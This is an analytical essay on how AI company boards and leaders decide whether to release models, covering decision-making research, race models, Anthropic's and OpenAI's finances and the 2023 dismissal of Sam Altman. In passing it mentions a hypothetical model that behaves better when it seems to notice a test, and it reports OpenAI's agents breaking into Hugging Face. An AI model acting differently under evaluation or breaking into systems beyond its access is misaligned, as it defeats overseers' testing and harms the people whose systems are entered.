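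Companies choose directors for their experience, so Macera's result is encouraging for boards, as long as that experience fits the decision. A director with twenty years on boards has had plenty of practice judging budgets and chief executives, but hardly anyone has practised judging whether a model has a hidden ability. A director who misjudges this may not find out for years.

High stakes sometimes made little difference to judgement. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people are known to get wrong, with a bonus worth either about a dollar or more than a month's income. With the large bonus, students spent 40% longer on the problems, but in five of the six tasks they made about as many mistakes as with the small one, and error rates still ranged from 40% to 90%. A panel of 68 experimental economists and trained students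 had expected the large bonus to improve performance by a quarter.

One of the problems is close to what a board faces when it reads a test result. It concerns breast cancer screening, but the same numbers can describe a test for a dangerous ability. Suppose one model in a hundred has the ability, the test detects it 80% of the time, and the test gives a false alarm for 9.6% of harmless models. After an alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous is

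0.01 × 0.80 / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 8%.

Most people guess far higher because they forget how rare the ability was. The same mistake can also make people too relaxed. If half of all models at that level had the ability, a model that passed the test would still have an 18% chance of being dangerous. High stakes won't teach a director the method, but a statistician could explain it in a few minutes. The large sums and dangers involved are therefore a reason to consult the right adviser, rather than to trust that serious people will get the answer right on their own.

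### Companies under threat

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* that individuals, groups and organisations all respond to a threat by taking in less information and passing control to fewer people higher up. As a result, they fall back on what they already do best. If this is right, a developer that felt threatened by a competitor would consult fewer people just when its usual procedure no longer suited the model it was deciding about.

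Staw and colleagues built the argument from earlier research and collected no new data. Amabile and Conti (1999), who applied the theory to a company that was cutting jobs, defined a threat as an outside event from which people expect harm to their vital interests. A competitor's stronger model might well fit that definition for a company that is losing customers, but it is harder to say whether it would for one whose revenue is multiplying. Muurlink, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Managerial autism*, looked at Australian firms that grew rapidly between 2005 and 2010 and described the stress inside them as often positive and mostly unrelated to outside events. DeBode and Mazzei (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed the literature and called for work on which kinds of threat cause rigidity and under what conditions.

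If companies do centralise under threat, they may save little time. Eisenhardt found no link between how concentrated power was and how fast a firm decided, since autocrats also delayed when they were anxious or short of information. *Politics of Strategic Decision Making in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt and Bourgeois, 1988), a companion study of eight microcomputer firms, found that autocratic chief executives and their subordinates both manoeuvred covertly for influence. Such manoeuvring gives people a reason to withhold information from each other.

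Organisations can train people to avoid some of these effects. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009), a paper on emergencies, recommends adopting the habits of organisations that run hazardous operations with few accidents. It also recommends crew resource management, an aviation training method that teaches crew members to speak up when they think the captain is wrong.

### Three directors and three warnings

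Groups are bad at pooling what their members know, even when nobody is hiding anything. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three invented candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best on the full set of facts. When every member had all the facts, 83% of groups chose that candidate. In other groups, each member saw only some of the candidate's good points, though the four members still had every fact between them. Fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate.

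For example, suppose three directors, Ana, Ben and Carla, are deciding whether to release a model. All three know two points in its favour: it passed the automated tests, and a large customer is waiting for it. Each also knows one warning that the others haven't heard. A tester told Ana that the model behaves better when it seems to notice a test. Ben knows that the outside evaluators had only four days. Carla knows that a safeguard fails in long conversations.

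Suppose that all five points carry equal weight, with three for holding the model back and two for releasing it. Each director knows both reasons to release it but only one reason not to, so all three arrive at the meeting in favour of release. Their decision then depends on which of them share what they know.

| Warnings mentioned | Ana's view | Ben's view | Carla's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Release, 2 to 1 | Release, 2 to 1 | Release, 2 to 1 |
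| Ana's | Release, 2 to 1 | Undecided, 2 to 2 | Undecided, 2 to 2 |
| Ana's and Ben's | Undecided, 2 to 2 | Undecided, 2 to 2 | Hold back, 3 to 2 |
| All three | Hold back, 3 to 2 | Hold back, 3 to 2 | Hold back, 3 to 2 |

If Ana, Ben and Carla vote straight away, they vote unanimously to release the model, and the minutes record no disagreement. Even after Ana and Ben have both spoken, only Carla has all the relevant information, and the other two can't see why she objects until she explains.

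The three warnings, each known to only one director, are unlikely to all come out. Suppose each director has an even chance of mentioning any fact they know. If all three know a fact, the chance that at least one of them mentions it is 1 − 0.5³, or 88%. A fact that only one of them knows comes up half the time, so all three warnings come up in just one meeting in eight. If the chair asks each director for their biggest worry, the chance of each warning coming out might rise to 90%, and all three would then come out nearly three times in four. Hurry could do real damage here, because a chair who is short of time will be glad that everybody already agrees and may not ask.

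*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of this kind, covering 3,189 groups. Groups whose members held different facts were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts. Discussion focused heavily on facts everyone already knew, and groups that brought out more of the scattered facts made better decisions. It made no difference whether groups talked in person or through a computer.

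This evidence is much stronger than the experiments with gambles, and a board is this kind of group, since its members hear different things from different people. But these studies don't show that speed causes the problem, since people fail to pool facts even without special time pressure. They also don't test secrecy, because the experimenters divided the facts among members who were free to share them. In a company, the executive who prepares the board's papers may leave out a warning, and the directors can't recover it by talking among themselves. Directors can question staff or postpone the vote, which students in a laboratory usually can't, but they first have to suspect that something is missing. That is why it matters so much what OpenAI's directors knew in November 2023.

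### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis gave the best-known explanation of why people in such meetings keep quiet. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), he argued that members of a close-knit group under stress start to care more about agreeing than about being right. They play down their own doubts and pressure anyone who objects. His main example was President Kennedy's decision to back the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Janis advised leaders to withhold their own preference at first and to assign someone to argue against the plan.

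Janis picked his cases of groupthink knowing how they had ended, and later tests supported only parts of his theory. Flowers (1977), in *A Laboratory Test of Some Implications of Janis's Groupthink Hypothesis*, put teams under leaders who either invited opinions or announced their own view early. Teams whose leaders invited opinions came up with more solutions and used more of the facts, but how close-knit the team was made no difference. Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues (1992), in *Assessing Political Group Dynamics*, compared accounts of historical decisions by political leaders. Poor procedure predicted pressure to agree, but neither the group's closeness nor the stress of the situation reliably did.

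This weakens the case against speed, because stress is the factor that rapid progress would add. A chief executive who opens the meeting by saying that the launch is going ahead can silence people even when progress is slow. The easiest remedy is to have the chief executive speak last, which takes no extra time.

### What applies to an AI company's board

None of these studies involved executives or directors of a frontier AI developer. The experiments used gambles with known odds or puzzles with a right answer, and most participants were students who had never met. Directors have advisers and weeks to think, and their main difficulty is often that nobody knows the odds. The results on four-second choices therefore apply poorly to them, although a three-week decision may still be made in a two-hour meeting where some directors are seeing the figures for the first time. The problem of scattered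 facts applies much better, because having more time doesn't ensure that a warning reaches the person who needs it.

Researchers could inexpensively test how review time affects a board's judgement by using mock boards, since no developer will randomly assign the time its board gets to review a real model. They could recruit former directors, give each director only some of the warnings about an invented model, and randomly allow some boards a day and others three weeks. They could then count how many warnings each board found. If the boards with three weeks found no more warnings than those with a day, longer reviews would do little good without a change in how directors get their information.

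## How stakes and competition push leaders to continue

A board may vote to go ahead with a model even after hearing every warning about it. Its members may believe that the model is dangerous and also that a competitor is about to build something similar with less care. If they are right, the company would lose its customers by stopping, and the less careful competitor would still build a dangerous model.

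Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a trap in which each company can slow only its own work. A company that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Every company can therefore act in good faith and still move faster than any of them thinks wise. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, cites a Bloomberg report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a slowdown with its competitors but that they might refuse. Anthropic took a similar position in the prospectus for its share sale, according to thezvi's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. On that reading, it will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

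A leader who cared only about safety could accept this argument, and so could one who cared only about money, since the loser of the race also loses revenue and investors. Both would speed up, so outsiders can't easily tell which motive a leader has.

### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the problem into a simple model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can get ahead by skimping on precautions. The model uses these symbols:

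- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, meaning how good it is at building AI. Chance determines each team's *c*, and every value from 0 to *µ* is equally likely.
- *µ* is the highest possible capability. When *µ* is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
- *s* is the team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). It is also the chance that the team's AI works without disaster if that team wins.
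- *c* − *s* is the team's score. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- *e* is enmity, which measures how bad it is to lose, from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).
- *Δ* is the lead, the gap in capability between the top two teams.

A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here *e* is the enmity between teams, which for a company could include lost revenue as well as distrust of what the winner would do.

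Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader chooses safety *s*₁. If the follower accepts second place, it gets 1 − *e* when the leader's AI works and nothing when it doesn't, which is worth *s*₁(1 − *e*) on average. To win instead, the follower has to make up for the lead by cutting its own safety to just below *s*₁ − *Δ*. Its AI would then work with roughly that probability, so winning is worth about *s*₁ − *Δ*. The follower is content to stay behind as long as

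*s*₁(1 − *e*) ≥ *s*₁ − *Δ*,

which simplifies to *s*₁ ≤ *Δ*/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the follower to overtake, and it can't have more than 1. Its safety level is therefore the smaller of 1 and *Δ*/*e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower would get a payoff of 0.3 by staying behind and almost 0.4 by cutting its own safety enough to win, so it would overtake. If the lead halves to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

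| Chance of disaster | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Lead of 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |

Neither team in this model is reckless or mistaken. The leader knows the odds exactly and would prefer to be safer, but it would lose if it were more careful.

Faster progress doesn't automatically make a leading company less careful. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest competitor. If the pace of research doubles, that lead represents twice as much capability, but each month spent checking a model also gives up twice as much. The company can therefore still spend the same number of months checking before it loses its lead. A faster pace makes the company less careful only if it also brings competitors closer in time, makes each model take longer to check, or makes losing worse. All three may be happening. In September 2026,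 two companies each led or shared the lead on one index. More capable models also give testers more to examine, and far more money is now at stake.

### When more information makes the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can take more risk when they know more about each other. They compared three situations: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or everyone knows every team's.

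When nobody knows anything, a team that shaves a small amount ε off its safety raises its chance of winning by about ε/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the cut gains ε*se*/*µ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to its own risk of disaster for nothing. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*), again with a maximum of 1. The formulas give these results for two teams:

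| What the teams know | Chance of disaster with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster with *µ* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing is reluctant to cut safety, because the cut will probably make no difference to who wins. But once both teams know they are nearly level, they also know that a small cut will decide the race. Armstrong and colleagues point out an exception, which appears in the second column. When enmity and the range of capabilities are both low, teams that know everything are safer than teams that know only their own capability, but less safe than teams that know nothing.

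This doesn't make secrecy a good policy. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder the trust teams need to reach an agreement. The teams in their model also choose a safety level once and can't change it after seeing what a rival does, whereas real companies make such decisions every few weeks.

In later models, companies can respond to each other, and this reverses the result. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two companies that earn income from their existing technology. Each advance raises the chance of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' income, but a company that stops advancing keeps its income. If each company sees immediately when the other stops and is confident that the other is rational, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

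*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model by the same economists, which adds safety research that advances at a fixed rate. In the model, danger begins when capability gets ahead of what safety research can handle, and it grows with the gap. If the risk of disaster, the speed of safety research and the companies' current income are all low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither company can gain by changing course alone. A slower pace is the only equilibrium when all three are high. In between, either can happen, depending on what the companies expect of each other. Companies find it harder to keep to a slower pace if they can hide new capabilities until they release them.

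The difference comes from what a company can do with the information. In the 2013 model, it can only use the information to decide how much safety to give up. In the 2026 models, it can slow down if its competitor does too, and speed up again if the competitor cheats. The later assumption is closer to how developers work, but developers can't immediately see when a competitor stops. They use models internally before releasing them, which creates the delay that worries Fudenberg and Koh.

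*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that companies race and deploy early no matter how large the catastrophe would be. The catastrophe would hurt both sides whoever caused it, so it doesn't affect the choice between going first and going second. Suppose a new model carries a 10% risk of catastrophe whether my company deploys it or yours does. If I'm sure that you will deploy, my waiting doesn't lower the risk and only lets you take the prize. But if my waiting would persuade you to wait, or if I could deploy the model at a risk of 2%, my choice would change the risk, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that restraint can't change the danger.

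### How much one company's restraint achieves

The 2013 model can also test the claim that a cautious leader only hands victory to someone worse. Armstrong and colleagues don't work through this case, but it follows from their payoffs. If the lead is again 0.2 and enmity 0.5, and the leader commits to complete safety and never gives way, the follower wins by setting its safety just below 0.8. The leader loses the race, but the chance of disaster falls from 60% to about 20%, because the follower has no reason to cut safety more than it needs to. The leader gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the same as it got by winning with a 60% chance of disaster.

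If the follower would take no precautions no matter what the leader does, the leader can win only with safety below 0.2, which means a risk of disaster of just over 80%. That is still better than the certain disaster that would follow if the reckless team won. The argument for continuing because someone worse might win is therefore much stronger when the competitor would be careless anyway than when it is careless only because of the race.

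Executives are poorly placed to judge how careful their competitors are. If the leaders of three companies each believe that theirs is the most careful, at least two of them are wrong. An executive who distrusts control by one company will want to stay in the race even if that company is careful. Some people think AI is so dangerous that one developer should hold the technology and share the gains. Altman told Politico that he understood this view but considered it "a completely unacceptable trade-off" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*).

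Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate how much one company's restraint achieves. The model follows three developers from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this takes 18 months if the companies race and 69 months if they all adopt the same limit on research. If only one company adopts the limit, the others slow down only partly, so the world gets some of the benefit, but much less than if all three did.

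Gan separates two reasons why companies race. Each company counts only its share of the danger that its speed adds, and each wants to beat the others to the market. Eliminating market competition first closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common limit. It closes less of the gap if companies already count all the danger they cause. Averaged over both orders, market competition accounts for 65% of the gap when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% when it is 25%. Even if every company had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, the risk in the 75% case would fall only to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% under the common limit.

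These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into research, then worked out how strongly they would have to care about winning to do so. Because Gan chose the strength of competition to match the assumed speed, the model can't establish that competition is why companies move fast. If the whole period lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of competition reproduces the assumed behaviour.

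Gan also finds that if every company published its research findings immediately, they would all slow to the coordinated pace, since none could get ahead and each would bear all the extra danger from its own research. Unlike telling a competitor how capable your model is, publishing findings gives away the means of catching up, so companies are unlikely to volunteer. Gan points out that real publication comes with delays, that companies would keep some research private, and that foreign competitors would read the findings too.

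Other critics argue that racing creates the danger its supporters use to justify it. If one company speeds up because it expects a competitor to do so, the competitor sees this and speeds up too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing shortens the time researchers have to study AI systems at each level of capability before stronger ones arrive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which is mainly about rivalry between the United States and China, warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. High enmity works the same way in the 2013 model, where a developer with a given lead takes fewer safety precautions as losing becomes worse for it.

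Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging teams or agreeing on common aims. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends their model by having companies promise in advance to share extreme profits. Losing would then be less bad for a company that trusted the winner to pay it a share.

### What the companies stand to lose

Anthropic had to disclose its finances before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) summarises the figures from its amended filing of 2 November. Less is certain about OpenAI's finances because it is still private. Some of its figures come from remarks by its executives, reported in Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) and Ryan's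 *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* (2026). Others, such as those in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026), come from press reports about talks with investors.

| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic's commitments to buy and lease, nearly all for computing | About $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months | Company filing |
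| Anthropic's cash and short-term investments on 30 September | $131.8 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic's value at its offering price of $83 a share | About $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares it may still have to issue | Offering price multiplied by number of shares |
| OpenAI's fundraising in March 2026 | $122 billion | Finance chief's remarks to staff, as CNBC reported them |
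| Growth in OpenAI's annualised revenue in the third quarter | 70% | President's remarks at a conference |
| OpenAI's next funding round | About $30 billion, at a valuation above $1.4 trillion | Press reports of unfinished talks |

The size of Anthropic's computing commitments became public in stages. Anthropic redacted the total from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) pointed out. Reuters had reported at least $518 billion over a decade, based on an earlier confidential prospectus, with about 80% payable whether or not Anthropic used the computing power. MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion, including spending that was possible but not certain. These estimates cover different things, so the higher November figure doesn't mean that Anthropic signed $88 billion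 of new deals in a week.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, an annual rate of about $68 billion, which is slightly less than the $69.8 billion in commitments due within twelve months. The company has enough cash to pay that amount, and it also raised a record $81.3 billion from its public offering (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). But the remaining commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly for years. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts these commitments with customers' freedom to leave at any time.

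A pause in training wouldn't stop revenue, and in the short run it might even raise profits. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion on serving customers and earned $16.3 billion from them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At least two-thirds of its computing bill went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic also said customers wanted more computing power than it had, so it could probably sell some of what a pause freed up. OpenAI had a similar shortage in September, when it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan to protect capacity for existing ones.

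Pausing would become expensive once customers moved to a competitor with a better model, and there is some sign that they do move. Thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to customers' dislike of some of its models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. That is a commentator's judgement, and Anthropic's revenue still rose 47% that quarter. The same customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). When budgets grow this fast, a company that loses a customer gives up much more revenue than that customer's current bill.

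Thezvi also reads the prospectus as a warning to investors that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research. If Anthropic believes this, its business depends on the work most likely to outpace its checks. A director would find it hard to propose delaying that work for a year without also proposing a new business plan.

Staff have money at stake too. At the public offering, Anthropic allowed employees other than the founders to sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, while most existing holders had to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. An employee with 100,000 shares owned $8.3 million worth at the offering price and $11.15 million worth when trading opened at $111.50. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion at that opening price. A long pause could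 lower the value of most of that employee's shares before they can be sold. This gives staff a reason to stay quiet about a warning, although it doesn't prove that any of them have.

Losses can also make a company look more desperate than it is. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge. The charge arose because investors held notes they could exchange for shares, and those notes became more valuable as Anthropic did. Anthropic's operating loss was $693 million, which is small for a company with that much cash, so it is not racing to avoid running out of money. It has far more to lose from falling behind than it did a year ago, but it can also draw on far more money if it decides to wait.

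In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, high income from existing products favours a slower pace because a disaster would end that income. A prosperous company may therefore have a stronger reason to be careful than a struggling one. But the model assumes that companies can see each other's capabilities and trust each other to respond, which the leaders of frontier developers don't yet do.

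### OpenAI puts off its share sale

On 11 September 2026, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year. He said it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" because so much was happening in safety, and that OpenAI must be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Anthropic kept to its plans and went public in November.

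OpenAI's delay in going public began before the company cited safety as a reason, so it may not be a case of giving up money for safety. When OpenAI announced on 8 June that it had confidentially filed for an offering, it said listing "may be a while" because some things were easier for a private company. Later that month, the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027. Business Today's *Sam Altman rules out OpenAI IPO as AI safety fears mount* (2026) links that caution to a volatile market, in which SpaceX shares had dropped sharply after an early rise. In August, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027".

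Friar left open an earlier listing if the business kept accelerating, and it did, with annualised revenue rising 70% in the third quarter. So Altman gave up a real chance to list earlier. But OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March, which Friar said gave it flexibility, and it was reportedly hurrying to complete its new private funding round before Anthropic listed. The decision is good evidence that Altman saw a conflict between shareholders' interests and safety, but weak evidence that he would accept a large loss to resolve it.

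### Self-interest, liability and reputation

Rosenbacke and colleagues choose to take leaders who make the race argument at their word. These leaders often become very rich if their companies keep going, so it is easy to suspect them of believing what suits them, though their argument can still be right. Rosenbacke and colleagues also recount that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and accused the developers of "gambling with our lives".

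Leaders' positions and conduct are better evidence of whether they are racing reluctantly than guesses about their motives. A reluctant leader should want rules that bind every competitor, let outsiders verify compliance, and accept the burden when the rules apply to their own company. Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both called publicly for a slower pace in September, which is consistent with wanting such rules. But calling for a joint slowdown commits them to little while nobody expects one, so their later conduct is more informative than their essays and interviews.

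Commercial incentives can also favour caution. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careful developers pay extra and move more slowly, but careless ones bear the risk of an accident themselves. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that customers discover a developer's carelessness and refuse its products. Suppose two companies share a market in proportion to their speed, and one can work 1.5 times as fast by ignoring safety, which raises its share from 50% to 60%. If customers discover this with probability *p* and abandon the company entirely, its expected share is 0.6 × (1 − *p*). If the precautions themselves cost nothing, caution is therefore more profitable when *p* is above about 17%.

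Real companies have some of these incentives. Ryan reports that OpenAI now gets most of its revenue from businesses and has learned that it must build their confidence in its technology. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus about harm from its models and its potential liability for that harm, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. Liability deters best when a company can afford to pay for the harm. It does little more to deter a disaster that would destroy the company, because a bankrupt developer can't compensate anyone.

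So far, customers have punished carelessness less severely than the model assumes. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, at the start of a quarter in which OpenAI's annualised revenue grew by 70%. Revenue might have grown faster without the break-in, and businesses that take many months to sign contracts may react later. But OpenAI's customers didn't leave in large numbers. If customers mainly choose the best AI model, a director who wants to delay a launch for more testing can't count on sales figures to support the case.

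## The dismissal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023

Directors who want to slow a company down have the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, even if they can't expect its customers to help them. OpenAI's board used that power when it fired Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Wednesday, Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him had left the board or were leaving it.

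On paper, few boards were better placed than OpenAI's to put safety before money. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it set up a business that could raise money from investors and pay them a limited return, but the nonprofit's board kept control, and the mission took priority over profits. The directors didn't answer to shareholders. If even they couldn't get the information they needed, or couldn't act on it, an ordinary board would probably do worse.

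Much of the detailed evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, alleging that they had abandoned the nonprofit's purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and on 18 May the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late. The jurors didn't have to decide whether Altman had misled anyone, so the verdict isn't evidence either way on that question.

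The witnesses testified under oath, but in a case brought by Musk, a competitor. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used testimony from Altman's former colleagues to attack his credibility. Two of those colleagues now run their own AI companies: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and a former director, and Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer. On the other hand, Sutskever's stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion at the time of the trial, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He and Murati had also supported Altman's return in 2023, so criticizing him made their own conduct harder to explain.

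### Six directors and four votes

At the start of 2023 OpenAI's board had nine members. Three resigned during the year and nobody replaced them. That left Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Sutskever and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

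OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any director without warning or a formal meeting. That took five votes on a board of nine, but only four on a board of six. Altman's opponents had exactly four once Sutskever joined the three outside directors, so the dismissal would have failed if any of them had changed their mind.

Altman could have used the same rule against them. Toner had co-written *Decoding Intentions*, a paper that criticised the hype around ChatGPT and praised Anthropic for delaying its chatbot Claude. According to The Decoder, Altman objected to the paper and allegedly met directors one at a time to get Toner removed, playing their statements off against each other. He would have needed two votes besides his own and Brockman's.

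The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a comment that Willison (2023) reproduced, argued that the paper was a pretext. Without Toner, the board would have had five members, and Altman and Brockman would have needed only one ally for a majority that could appoint directors who agreed with them. Gwern thought both sides understood this and had therefore never agreed on replacements for the directors who had left. Gwern was an outsider guessing at motives, but the arithmetic is right, and it gave Altman's opponents a reason to act while they still had four votes.

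### What directors say Altman kept from them

The best-known complaint concerns the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner said in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice and learned of the launch on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release without any communication with it (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*). Her testimony should be treated with caution because she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but it fits Toner's account.

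Altman doesn't appear to dispute this. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* quotes a reply in which he explained that OpenAI had thought of ChatGPT as a low-key research release and hadn't expected what followed. His explanation is believable, but it is also a good argument against letting executives decide what is important enough to tell the board. If they report only the launches they expect to matter, directors won't hear about those that matter unexpectedly. OpenAI could have avoided the problem with a simple rule that directors be told about every public release beforehand.

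Toner also said that Altman presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI without telling the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of Altman, writes in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board* that Altman gave up the fund after Dan Primack, a journalist at Axios, drew attention to it. Marcus had sat beside Altman at a Senate hearing where Altman said he had no equity in OpenAI. The fund mattered because the nonprofit structure depended on directors who didn't profit personally from the company's growth.

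The complaints about safety reviews are more serious. Toner said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety procedures. A New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in April 2026, included an example. In late 2022, Altman allegedly told the board that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel hadn't approved the most controversial ones, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*.

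Murati gave a similar account under oath, saying Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, which wasn't true. Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that when a lawyer asked Murati whether she thought Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Musk's lawyer made a comparable allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, which Altman announced less than two weeks before his dismissal.

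David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that no board could accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side paid Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he had to assume its version of events was true, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). But the principle doesn't depend on who paid him. Directors can rarely test a model themselves, so they rely on someone telling them truthfully whether the tests took place. A false answer is worse for them than no answer because it leads them to stop asking.

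Toner found the discrepancy by asking to see the documents, which took no technical skill and apparently little time. A board with a week to review a launch could do the same if it asked every time and got the documents from the safety panel rather than from the person who wanted to launch.

### Sutskever's dossier

The board's case grew out of conversations with OpenAI executives. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Sutskever told the court that for at least a year he had considered removing Altman, and that he had discussed it with Murati "for a long time". At the board's request, he wrote a document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He spent about a year collecting the evidence.

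Sutskever said in sworn pretrial testimony in 2025 that the document was 52 pages long. The New Yorker described about 70 pages of memos that drew partly on internal messages and personnel records. Its count included material about Brockman, which may explain the difference.

The facts about Altman's conduct were scattered among several people. One executive knew what he had said about the lawyers, another knew what he had promised a colleague, and a director knew what he had told the board. None of these facts looked decisive alone. McCauley spoke in her deposition of "buckets of concerns", including resistance to oversight, lies and repeated crises, and said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them.

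But Sutskever was hardly neutral, since Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023, shortly before Sutskever approached other directors. Altman should have had a chance to answer Sutskever's document, but he heard of his dismissal only minutes before it took effect. The directors may have feared that if they showed him the evidence, he would find the votes to remove one of them first. Their case against him was therefore untested when they dismissed him, and they didn't publish it afterward.

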